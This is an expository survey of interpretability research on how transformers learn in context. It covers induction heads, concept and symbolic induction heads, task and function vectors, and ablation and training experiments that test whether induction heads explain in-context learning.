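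Training can find the pattern because a token's parent carries more information about it than any other earlier token. Information from the other earlier tokens reaches it only through the parent, and some is lost on the way. Nichani and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model, the training signal for first-layer attention is strongest at the parent. They also proved that the trained model predicts well on tables unlike those in training, as long as no transition is too improbable.

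When a token has several parents, the circuit needs a separate first-layer head for each one. Trained models did assign their heads this way, but the proof does not cover this case. *Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues) proves a related result for a model with several heads and a feed-forward layer. When trained on chains in which each token depends on several earlier ones, the model converges to a generalised induction head that matches on a learned feature of the context.

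The problem is harder when the pattern changes from one sequence to the next. In *Selective Induction Heads*, D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025) used the same table of probabilities for every sequence but varied the lag, which is how far back the relevant token is. The model could store the table in its weights, but had to infer the lag from each sequence.

Suppose that a leads to b, b to c and c to a, each with probability 0.8, and that every other transition has probability 0.1. The sequence so far is a a b b c c a, and the lag is either 1 or 2. With a lag of 1, the next token depends on the final a and is probably b. With a lag of 2, it depends on the c just before the final a and is probably a.

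The earlier tokens show which lag is right. The second b is unlikely if it depends on the b just before it (0.1), but likely if it depends on the a two places back (0.8). The second c favours a lag of 2 in the same way, and the other tokens from the third onwards fit both lags equally well. The circuit that D'Angelo and colleagues constructed makes this comparison in three layers:

1. At each position, the first layer scores every possible lag by how probable it makes the token there, and rescales the scores to add up to 1. For the second b, they are 0.11 for a lag of 1 and 0.89 for a lag of 2.
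2. The second layer gathers these scores from across the sequence. From the third token to the seventh, the averages are 0.34 and 0.66.
3. The third layer attends to the position that the winning lag points to, here the last c, and copies its token. The output weights then turn c into a prediction of a.

This selective induction head does not search for an earlier copy of the current token, so it is an induction head only in a broader sense than Olsson and colleagues used. Counting what followed every three-token context would be a poor alternative, because with five symbols and lags of up to 3, the model would have to estimate 625 probabilities from a sequence of 128 tokens.

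Three-layer transformers trained on this task, including standard ones, performed as well as the constructed circuit, and their attention in the first and third layers was nearly identical to the circuit's. Two-layer models failed with every arrangement of heads the researchers tried, and using more than three layers brought no improvement. The second layer is less well understood. When it had only one head, trained models did better than the constructed version by combining the scores in a way the researchers could not interpret. The proof that the correct lag gets the highest average score covers only special cases, such as a choice between two lags, and the researchers rely on numerical tests for the rest.

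### From toy chains to language

The main models in these studies had only two or three layers, and their chains typically had ten symbols or fewer. Edelman and colleagues left the extension to natural language open, and *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* leaves deeper models, large models and ordinary text to future work. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that Edelman and colleagues assumed unlimited training data. They trained some models on one distribution of tables and tested them on another, mainly to see how quickly the models learned. The proof by Nichani and colleagues also covers tables unlike those in training, but only for a simplified model whose two layers learn one after the other.

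There are hints that language models do something similar. According to *Selective Induction Heads*, Timothy Nguyen showed in 2024 that transformers may also rely on rules based on short word sequences in natural language, though how a model chooses between these rules remains poorly understood. In Adam Scherlis's replication, one-token and two-token matches together accounted for more of an induction head's effect than one-token matches alone. A head that combines evidence from shorter and longer matches could produce this result, but so could other mechanisms, and the replication did not test the soft-matching formula.

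Language also differs from these chains in that the relevant lag can change from word to word. A verb may depend on a subject ten words back and the next word on the verb itself, so a model's circuits would have to choose the lag again at each step. In the selective induction task, one lag holds for the whole sequence, so the evidence for it builds up with every token.

The symbols in a random chain also have no meanings, so renaming them would not change the task. D'Angelo and colleagues (2026) use this symmetry to explain why their models learned to check only whether two tokens are identical. But words can have similar meanings without being identical. After "the doctor examined the", an earlier "the physician examined the" is better evidence about the next word than "the jeweller examined the", but the soft-matching formula gives both the same weight.

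## Heads that carry meanings and tasks instead of tokens

An induction head that looks for identical tokens cannot translate "temple" as "Tempel" or answer "Cairo" when the prompt contains only other capitals. Language models can do both, so they must carry something besides token identity from earlier in the prompt to the end. This could be the word's meaning in translation and the task in the capitals prompt.

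### Concept induction heads

An ordinary induction head copies a word one token at a time. Feucht and colleagues looked for what they call concept induction heads, which carry a whole word at once. They reasoned that such a head should help predict a word's second token before the first has appeared.

Their test prompt contains random tokens, a word such as "waxwing" (split into "w", "ax" and "wing"), and then the same random tokens again, followed by "w". They alter the prompt by replacing everything before the repeat with other random tokens, so it no longer shows that "ax" comes next. They then save one head's output at the last random token before the second "w" in the intact prompt and insert it at the same position in the altered one. The head's concept copying score is the resulting rise in the probability of "ax", averaged over 1,024 names. For the token copying score, they replace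 the word with random tokens and measure the rise in the probability of the very next token.

The researchers scored every head in four models, each with about seven or eight billion parameters. The two scores were uncorrelated, and few heads ranked near the top on both. To test whether a head could earn a high concept score by copying several arbitrary tokens together, the researchers also measured the rise for the second of several random tokens. The largest rise was at most a third of what the best concept heads produced with real names.

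The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens within a word. When Llama-2-7b was about to repeat "windowpane" ("window", "p", "ane"), its token induction heads attended to "window" and its concept induction heads to "ane". Earlier studies had found that models tend to store the meaning of a multi-token word at its last token, so a head that copies meanings would have to attend there. But some heads attended to both tokens, and across the model's heads, the correlation between the concept copying score and attention to the last token was only 0.44.

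Feucht and colleagues then gave the models a list of ten words and had them complete a parallel list, such as the English translations. They ablated the highest-scoring heads of each kind by replacing their outputs with averages. In Llama-2-7b, this had the following effects:

| Task | Without concept induction heads | Without token induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Little change | Fails |
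| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |

Either kind of head can copy English words, so accuracy stayed high when either kind was ablated. Concept induction heads thus give models a second route, which lets them paraphrase when their token induction heads are ablated. When the researchers ablated Llama-3-8b's token induction heads and asked it to copy a short Python loop, it rewrote the loop as a list comprehension, a more compact form of the same instruction. They compare the effect to deep dyslexia, in which a patient with a brain injury may read "canary" aloud as "parrot".

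The separation was weaker for words that fit into a single token, which suggests that token induction heads can help with meaning when a word doesn't have to be assembled from several tokens. The effects of removing token induction heads were also less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

Concept induction heads seem to carry meanings that are independent of language. The researchers took a prompt that translates "child" from Spanish to Italian and saved the outputs of these heads at the last token. When they inserted those outputs into a prompt that translates a different word from Japanese to Chinese, Llama-2-7b produced the Chinese word for "child". The inserted outputs changed which word the model translated, but not the language it translated into. Information about the output language must therefore reach the end of the prompt in some other way.

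### Rules over variables

Some patterns follow a rule that doesn't depend on which tokens appear or what they mean. In the sequence "lamp fish lamp, rope coin rope, desk moon", the next word should be "desk", because the third item in each group repeats the first. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studied this rule, ABA, and the rule ABB, in which the third item repeats the second. Given two complete examples made of randomly chosen tokens, Llama3-70B answered correctly 95% of the time.

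They propose that three kinds of attention head work in sequence:

1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, compare the third item of each example with the two before it. At the second "lamp", such a head finds the match with the first item and writes down that item's position in the example instead of the word itself. This position serves as a variable, like A in ABA.
2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, attend from the end of the prompt to the third item of each finished example and copy its variable. The model now has the information that an A comes next.
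3. **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, find the item that plays the role of A in the unfinished example and copy its token, "desk".

To distinguish heads that carry variables from heads that carry tokens, the researchers patched head outputs between matched prompts. The ABB prompt "fish lamp lamp, coin rope rope, moon desk" has the same answer as the ABA prompt above, but "desk" is the second item of its group instead of the first. Suppose a head's output from the ABB prompt replaces its output in the ABA prompt. If the output carries the token, the model will still answer "desk". If it carries the role, the model should repeat the second item of the unfinished group and answer "moon". Patches to early layers at the third items, and to middle layers at the end of the prompt, shifted the prediction towards "moon".

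To test for retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule the same and swapped the last two tokens. A head that carries a token would change the answer, but one that carries a role would not. Late layers at the end of the prompt changed the answer, as expected of heads that carry tokens.

Ablation supported the same conclusion. Removing the top-scoring heads of any one kind quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Removing low-scoring heads from the same layers did so only when almost every head in the model had been removed.

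Symbolic induction heads are distinct from ordinary induction heads. Across the model's heads, the score for carrying variables had a correlation of only 0.13 with the prefix-matching score. The symbolic heads' outputs are not perfectly abstract, because they retain some information about the particular tokens. The task is also narrow, since under both rules the model only has to find what role the third item played before and reuse it. The results therefore do not show that these heads could continue a longer or less regular sequence of variables.

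### Extracting a task vector

Two groups found in 2023 that a single vector can convey a relation such as the one between countries and capitals. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, took it from the residual stream. For the capitals task, their procedure would work like this:

1. Run the model on "Greece → Athens, China → Beijing, Peru → Lima, Sweden →" and save the residual stream at the last arrow after a middle layer. Sweden is a dummy query, whose answer nobody needs.
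2. Run the model on "Egypt →" alone, and replace the stream at the arrow in the same layer with the saved vector.

The second prompt contains no examples, and the saved vector comes from a prompt that never mentions Egypt. If the model answers "Cairo", the instruction to name a capital must have come from the vector. Hendel and colleagues tried this on 18 tasks with seven models. With the vector, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with the full prompt, while accuracy without examples or a vector was 10–20%.

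They also left the examples of one task in the prompt and inserted the vector for another. With examples of picking the last item of a list and a vector for picking the first, the model gave the first item in 78% of cases. With examples of the past tense and a vector for the "-ing" form, it gave the "-ing" form in 95%. The vector can therefore override examples in the prompt as well as substitute for missing ones.

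Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built their vector from individual attention heads. They first averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts for a task. Then they shuffled the answers in a prompt, as in "Greece: Lima, China: Athens, Peru: Beijing, Egypt:", and inserted the head's average output from the intact prompts. Write a_h for the output of head h and ā_h,t for its average on task t. The head's effect on one prompt is:

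$$\text{effect}_h=P(\text{answer}\mid\text{shuffled prompt},\ a_h:=\bar a_{h,t})-P(\text{answer}\mid\text{shuffled prompt})$$

If "Cairo" has a probability of 0.20 in the shuffled prompt and 0.26 after the insertion, the effect is 0.06. The researchers averaged the effects over prompts and tasks and selected the heads with the highest averages, the set 𝒜. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task:

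$$v_t=\sum_{h\in\mathcal A}\bar a_{h,t}$$

In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, they used 10 of the 448 heads. They added the vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks:

| Added to the residual stream | Shuffled examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| Average residual stream from the task's prompts | 79.5% | 9.5% |
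| Function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |

Selecting heads works better than using the average residual stream because most of what the stream contains at that point is unrelated to the task. Accuracy with shuffled examples starts high because even wrong answers show what kind of answer is expected. All these figures cover only questions that the model answered correctly with ten intact examples, so the function vector recovers somewhat more than half of the model's performance with those examples. In Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, the vector raised accuracy without examples from 8.2% to 83.8%.

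The vector also works in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J completed *The word "x" means*, with a real word in place of x, it gave an antonym 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55% of the time with it. With the vector, it gave an antonym about 53% of the time even when the sentence called for a synonym.

Later papers have varied the method. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares these function vector heads with induction heads and averages the effects over 37 tasks. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) extracts a separate vector from every prompt, because an average over many prompts cannot show how the examples in one prompt combine. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how much their outputs on a task's prompts differ from their outputs on general text, which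 avoids the need to patch every head in turn.

Feucht and colleagues also inserted the outputs of function vector heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one. Llama-2-7b then translated the same German word, but into English instead of Russian. Inserting the outputs of concept induction heads had instead changed the word and kept the language. The two groups overlap, since a single head ranks first on both scores in each of the two Llama models.

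The symbolic induction heads in Llama3-70B, by contrast, are largely the same as its function vector heads. Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between heads' scores for the two roles. In their task, the function vector would therefore carry a variable that determines which item later heads retrieve.

### How the vector forms

Function vector heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples, such as "Athens" and "Beijing". Todd and colleagues note that this resembles the attention of an induction head, although not all of these heads behave like induction heads on other repeated text. An answer token must receive information about its question before it can be informative about the task.

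In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly a language model's loss depended on each attention link and found signs of these two steps. In layer 10, each answer drew mainly on its own question–answer pair. In layer 12, the final arrow drew on all the answers, and layer 13 was the best place to insert a task vector.

They propose that the vector blends the prompt's example pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), … into one, using the same weighted sum for the x's and the y's, and that the model uses this blend as it would a single pair. They proved that a simplified transformer with linear attention (attention without the softmax) has weights that produce such a blend and where training could stop. In their trained linear models, inserting the vector worked about as well as giving one real example.

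In Llama-13B, the inserted vector was less clearly equivalent to one example. Without other examples in the prompt, it did about as well as one real example on factual tasks (69% against 70%), but much better on grammatical ones such as forming plurals (85% against 56%). The vector may be an unusually good example because blending ten examples removes the peculiarities of each, but it could also hold something that no example holds.

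Dong and colleagues also found that these vectors brought no direct benefit in the linear models, which did equally well whether or not the training prompts contained arrows where a vector could form. They explain the vectors as a backup. If training randomly deletes some tokens, a summary of the examples elsewhere in the prompt limits the damage.

Experiments on other small models do not fit this theory well. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained three-layer transformers from scratch on pairs that follow a linear rule, with a new rule for each prompt. Task vectors formed when the prompt began with a special token and nothing separated each x from its y. They found no evidence of task vectors in the format with arrows, although Dong and colleagues' theory predicts one at every arrow. The two sets of models differ in their attention and in how they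 represent position, and either difference could explain the conflicting results. Yang, Lin and colleagues suspect that a language model learns from ordinary text what an arrow means and summarises the task there, while nothing in the training of a model that sees only numbers would teach it to do so.

Even in the favourable format, the vectors were often weak. They were less distinct in deeper models, apparently because the information was spread over several layers. The researchers therefore added a loss term that rewards the model for solving the task from a vector at a chosen place. This made the vectors much more effective without harming performance on full prompts. Ordinary training evidently puts little pressure on a model to store the whole task in one place.

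### Tasks that one vector does not capture

If a task vector is a single blended example, there should be tasks it cannot express. In Dong and colleagues' linear model, the rule learned from one pair (x, y) is the matrix W = yxᵀ, which turns every input into a multiple of y. To switch the case of a letter, W would have to turn "a" into "A" and "A" into "a". Both outputs are multiples of y, so the vectors for "a" and "A" would have to be multiples of each other. Applying W twice must also return the original letter, so the two vectors must be either identical or negatives of each other.

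The researchers built such two-way tasks by mixing a task with its reverse in the same prompt, and tested them on Llama-7B with ten examples:

| Task | Vector, each direction alone | Vector, both directions mixed | Full prompt, both directions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case and upper case | 0.91 and 0.99 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| English and French | 0.84 and 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Singular and plural | 0.78 and 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
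| Antonyms | (already two-way) | 0.73 | 0.83 |

Switching the case of letters is the clearest failure. The model made no mistakes with the full prompt, but with the vector it tended to produce the right letter without reliably using the right case. The translation result is weaker evidence, because the model also made many errors with the full prompt. The good result on antonyms fits the theory only if the model represents opposites roughly as negatives of each other, which is a strong assumption about words such as "happy" and "sad".

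A model can use more than one task vector. When the researchers gave Llama-13B four examples of a two-way task and inserted a different task vector at every arrow, accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 70.4% for a single vector and 67.2% for the examples alone. The gain is in the predicted direction but small.

Another kind of failure occurs when no single example reveals the rule. In *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2024), Zheng, Ma and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B examples of letter strings labelled 0 if they had fewer than six characters and 1 otherwise. One example, such as "wkc → 0", fits many rules, and the model needed more than seven examples to exceed 80% accuracy. On country capitals, by comparison, one example raised accuracy from zero to 70%.

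Inserting the vector from the end of the prompt worked well for capitals, but on string length it left the model near chance (50%). The researchers then took a prompt with random labels and, at each label, inserted the residual stream from the same place in a correctly labelled prompt. This helped in the middle layers, and more so when they patched more examples. They concluded that each label holds its own part of the rule, a local vector that the model combines with the others only when it answers.

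The capitals task also had local vectors at the answers. These had their greatest effect in earlier layers than the vector at the end of the prompt, so the model seems to collect them into one summary. Zheng and colleagues found no sign that it does this for string length.

In the wider set of tests, the local vectors recovered only part of the full prompt's accuracy. On strings made of a's and b's, accuracy was 0.78 with the full prompt, 0.66 with the local vectors and 0.61 with an averaged task vector. When the rule was whether a digit was at least 5, the averaged task vector did slightly better than the local ones (0.62 against 0.60). The local method also inserts one vector per example instead of one in total, which gives it an advantage. The results are good evidence that a single vector is not enough for such rules, but weaker evidence that the local vectors contain everything the model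 uses.

A fixed task vector is also inadequate if the right vector depends on the query. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) treats the ideal task vector as the difference that the examples make to the model's internal state, and finds that this difference varies from query to query, so a fixed vector cannot reproduce it. Vectors calculated from the query came closer, and using a small neural network to calculate them improved accuracy further. Hendel and colleagues had found that vectors for the same task stay close together when the dummy query changes, but the remaining variation evidently matters.

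### From a vector to a subspace

Task information could also occupy several directions. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, looked for a small set of directions (a subspace) that carries it for 34 relations, such as country to capital. They chose the directions in which the residual stream of Llama-3-8B varied most consistently with the desired outputs. At layer 30, the subspace had 73 dimensions, compared with 4,096 for the full residual stream.

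Accuracy was 66.0% on prompts with intact examples and 40.0% on prompts with corrupted ones. Copying only the learned 73-dimensional subspace of the stream from an intact run to a corrupted one raised accuracy to 60.5%, closing 78.8% of the gap. Copying the other 4,023 dimensions left it at 40.0%. Another test measured how often copying a subspace could make the model answer according to a different relation. The learned subspace succeeded in 58.8% of cases, and a random subspace of the same size in 2.3%.

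These controls show that the 73 directions matter much more than their number would suggest, but not that they carry the task. The inserted state comes from a run on the same question, two layers before the end of the model, where it may already contain the answer. Copying the representation of "Cairo" would improve accuracy just as well as copying the instruction to name a capital. The depth at which the patch works also suggests that it copies the answer. Its effect was near zero up to layer 14 and rose steeply after layer 21, whereas function vectors have their strongest effect in early and middle layers and lose it in late ones. Taking the state from a run on a dummy query, as Hendel and colleagues did, would distinguish the two explanations.

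### One task, several representations

A vector can make a model perform a task without being the model's only representation of it. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found that function vectors extracted from open-ended questions were nearly orthogonal to those extracted from multiple-choice questions about the same concept. They also looked for heads whose outputs stay similar when the question format changes, and found them in similar layers to the function vector heads, but the two sets of heads are different.

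Todd and colleagues earlier found that GPT-J's function vectors work across formats. Across 20 templates with different labels and punctuation, the vectors raised accuracy without examples from 6.2% to 40.0%. The two findings are compatible, partly because new punctuation changes the prompt much less than a switch to multiple choice does. A vector from one format may also work in another even if the model would produce a different vector in that second format. In that case, the function vector for "antonym" is one of several internal states that lead the model to produce an antonym.

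*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) identifies lexical task heads, another group of heads that represent tasks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They hardly overlap with the 20 strongest function vector heads. A study that ablates only one of these groups could therefore underestimate how much the model relies on task representations.

### A known task or a new rule

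A vector that makes a model name capital cities might select a procedure that the model learned in training. Or it might specify the rule itself, in enough detail for the model to follow it without having seen it in training.

Most tasks that produce good vectors are familiar ones, such as translation, plurals and capitals. When Hendel and colleagues converted the capitals vector into scores for tokens, "capital" and "cities" were among the top ten, as we would expect if the vector were a label for the task. Function vectors also stop working if researchers add them in the last layers, so later layers must still carry out the task. However, Todd and colleagues found that the words a vector favours are not enough to reconstruct it. They could also combine some tasks by adding their vectors, which would not work if the vectors were unrelated labels.

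With small models, researchers can control which tasks are familiar. In models trained on a fixed set of Markov chains, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) found task vectors that represent how probable each known chain is, given the sequence so far. Such a vector can express uncertainty between known tasks but cannot represent a new one.

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) proves that this limit holds. The vectors for three known tasks and all their mixtures lie in a flat triangle, and in general K tasks span at most K − 1 dimensions. New tasks may differ from one another in many more ways. The proof assumes that nearby vectors lead to similar predictions, so only a limited number of clearly different predictions fit into this small space. A model can therefore predict accurately on a wide range of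 new tasks only if its internal state moves outside the space of known task vectors.

The theorem shows that a vector cannot encode a new rule as a mixture of a few old ones, but it leaves open whether a vector can encode one in another way. Yang, Lin and colleagues trained small models on prompts that each followed a linear rule with its own weights, drawn from a continuous range. An inserted vector gave an average squared error of about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for guessing, so it carried some information about a rule the model had probably never seen exactly. Part of that information may have been which cluster the rule belonged to, because the weights came from six clusters and identifying the right one would already reduce the error.

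For language models, the evidence is harder to interpret. The ABA task uses arbitrary tokens, but text contains many patterns in which something recurs after an interruption, so Llama3-70B may have recognised a rule it already knew. Labelling strings by their length is a better candidate for a new rule, since the cut-off at six characters is arbitrary and the model has to infer it from the examples. On that task, LLaMA-7B could use the full prompt, but with a single vector it did barely better than guessing.

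## Do induction heads explain in-context learning?

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large transformers. "Most" refers to their in-context learning score. Their hypothesis covers both heads that copy exactly and heads that match a similar earlier context, then predict something similar to what followed it. They called their evidence preliminary and indirect.

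### The 2022 argument

The researchers analysed 34 transformers: small attention-only models, small models that also had feed-forward layers, and large models with up to about 13 billion parameters. The table gives their own ratings of how well each premise supports the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning.

| Premise | Kind of evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward layers | Large |
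|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads form as the score jumps | Correlational | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Changing the architecture moves both | Interventional | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Removing the heads lowers the score | Causal | Strong | Medium | No ablations |
| The same heads also do looser matching | Examples | – | – | Plausible |
| The known circuit ought to help prediction | Analysis of weights | Weak | – | – |
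| Small and large models develop alike | Analogy | – | – | By analogy |

The jump came between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, or 1–2% of the way through for a large model. Models gained more than 75% of their final score in this window, and the loss curve had a visible bump there. One-layer models, which cannot form ordinary induction heads, had no bump and very little in-context learning. No scheduled change in the training settings coincided with the window, and small models trained on a different dataset behaved the same way, but something else could still have produced both changes.

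To test the connection, the researchers changed the architecture. They introduced a "smeared key", which mixes the key at each position with the key at the position before it:

$$k'_j=\sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+\big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

α is learned separately for each head, and σ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. In the sequence A B C A, the key at B can now include information about A without an earlier layer. With smeared keys, one-layer models showed the jump they otherwise lack, and deeper models showed it earlier. This is better evidence for induction heads than timing alone, but smeared keys help any mechanism that uses the preceding token. Olsson and colleagues concluded only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large improvement in in-context learning.

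The ablations in Olsson et al. (2022) are the strongest evidence that induction heads explain in-context learning. In small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. The ablations are harder to interpret in models with feed-forward layers, where some in-context learning could come from attention and feed-forward layers working together.

The case that induction heads explain in-context learning in large models rests mostly on timing and analogy. The translation and pattern-matching heads described earlier show that an induction head can do more than copy, but they are only a handful of examples. Small and large models followed similar paths in training, and the researchers suggested that a change in mechanism would have shown up in their measurements. They also gave a good reason for doubt, which is that larger models have more heads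 and so have room for other circuits that combine heads across layers. If all such circuits form at the same time, induction heads could be a minority of what appears in the window.

### Ablating induction heads in larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ablated heads in two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They measured accuracy on tasks with examples in the prompt instead of the in-context learning score. They ranked heads by prefix matching on random tokens and replaced the outputs of the top 1% (about ten heads in Llama-3-8B) or 3% with averages. As a control, they ablated the same number of random heads from the same layers.

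In one task, the model labels letter sequences "Foo" if they alternate between two letters, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if they are random. In another, it labels pairs of words by category, such as a fruit followed by an animal. The labels have no meaning, so the model has to learn them from the prompt. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with ten examples in the two-label tasks and 20 in the four-label task:

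| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, alternating letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2-20B, alternating letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
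| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, four labels | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

Guessing would give about 50% with two labels, so without the top 3% of these heads Llama-3-8B could barely do the letter task.

They also tested seven language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, and measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. On telling subjective from objective sentences, removing induction heads making up 1% of all heads cut Llama-3-8B's improvement by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for removing random heads. On sentiment, it cut the improvement by 113%, so the examples now slightly reduced accuracy. In both models, removing induction heads generally hurt accuracy with examples more than accuracy without them, which suggests that the damage was specific to using the examples. Hate-speech detection was an exception in Llama-3-8B.

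To find out what the heads were doing on the pattern tasks, Crosbie and Shutova kept them and blocked only the attention that induction would predict. In the word-pair tasks, for example, a fruit could no longer attend to words that had followed other fruits. In Llama-3-8B, blocking this attention hurt performance nearly as much as removing the heads in most settings, and in InternLM2-20B it usually hurt performance more. This supports the idea that these heads can match categories as well as identical words.

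However, the test also blocked attention to the labels that followed earlier colons, and function vector heads attend to these labels too. If some of the blocked heads were also function vector heads, the test would have disrupted both functions. In addition, the answer in all these tasks is a label that normally appears in the examples, so a head can produce it by copying the right label. The results are much weaker evidence about prompts whose answer, such as "Cairo", does not appear in the examples.

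### Separating two kinds of head

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave each head an induction score and a function vector score, then took the top 2% on each. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. The scores were still related, since a typical function vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa.

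This relationship can make an ablation study misleading. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores may also remove some that encode the task, and a control that removes random heads would not reveal this. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran each ablation twice. They first removed the highest-scoring heads of one kind regardless of their score for the other, then repeated the test but kept any head in the top 2% for the other kind.

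They removed between 1% and 20% of heads and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples each. When they did not protect function vector heads from removal, removing induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, consistent with Crosbie and Shutova's result. When they did protect function vector heads, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Removing function vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially when induction heads were protected. The difference between the effects of removing the two kinds of head grew with model size, and in the 70-million-parameter model both kinds mattered about equally.

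The comparison gives function vector heads a slight advantage. Researchers identify these heads by how much they restore correct answers in prompts with examples, which is close to what the test measures, whereas induction heads are identified using random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this advantage by using separate tasks to find the heads and to test them. The advantage also cannot explain why protecting a small group of function vector heads removes most of the apparent effect of induction heads.

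Crosbie and Shutova's results may therefore depend partly on heads that act as both induction heads and function vector heads. Copying a label also helps more on their tasks than on many of Yin and Steinhardt's. Repeating the letter task in Llama-3-8B while leaving function vector heads intact would help separate these explanations.

The same uncertainty applies to speech. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) studied SpiritLM, a version of Llama-2-7B trained further on mixed text and speech. The prompt gave a written sentence with its spoken version, then a new written sentence for the model to speak. One example clearly improved performance, even when the two sentences had no words in common. Removing the top induction heads eliminated the model's in-context learning.

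Copying spoken words from the example could not have produced the right sentence, so these heads must contribute something else, such as the link between text and speech. But Yin and Steinhardt's 12 models included Llama-2-7B, the model SpiritLM is built on. In that model, removing the induction heads had little effect when the function vector heads were left intact. The induction heads may have taken on a larger role during SpiritLM's speech training, or the SpiritLM ablation may have removed heads that also encode the task.

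### Training a model with little reason to copy

An ablation shows what a trained model relies on, but not whether it could have learned the task another way. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by changing the training. Their method, HAPAX, is named after *hapax legomena*, words that occur only once in a text.

HAPAX ignores the loss on any token that completes a pair of tokens already seen in the same context. If a text mentions "Mrs Velnak" twice, HAPAX ignores the loss on the second "Vel" and the second "nak". The model still reads these tokens and can use them to predict others. The loss on the second "Mrs" still counts unless the same token came before "Mrs" both times.

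The researchers trained two models with a billion parameters each, one normally and one with HAPAX. Both used the same settings, random seed and 41.7 billion tokens of text, but HAPAX excluded 13.2 billion of those tokens (31.7%) from the loss. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than the normal model's.

Training on fewer tokens did not cause this drop. In a control run, the researchers excluded the same number of tokens at random. After 5,000 steps, the control repeated random tokens with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the normal model and 13.3% for HAPAX.

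Copying tasks suffered as well. When the task was to pick the first of three words, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 19.1%. The researchers then tested 34 tasks that they classed as abstractive, with five examples in each prompt. Some of these have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears in the examples. They therefore ran every task again with the right answer kept out of the examples. The table gives average accuracy in per cent:

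| Tasks | Normal | HAPAX | Normal, answer kept out | HAPAX, answer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and spelling (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Grammar and word meaning (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Facts (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

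In the ordinary test, HAPAX did better on 13 of the 22 tasks that showed a statistically significant difference. With the answer kept out, it did better on 26 of 28. The two models also began to improve at similar points in training.

The figure of 26 out of 28 partly reflects how the test works. If a sentiment task has only the labels "positive" and "negative", excluding the correct one means all five examples show the wrong one. A model that copies labels will then fail, and the normal model's accuracy on sentiment fell from 64.6% to 2.7%. Grammar and translation are fairer comparisons because excluding the answer makes almost no difference there. HAPAX did better on both, although neither model could translate well. On country capitals, HAPAX scored 42.3% in the ordinary test and the normal model scored 29.6%.

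Copying may hurt performance on such tasks, since induction heads make the wrong capitals from the examples more likely. All of HAPAX's training signal also comes from tokens that exact copying cannot predict, which could improve its other skills. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

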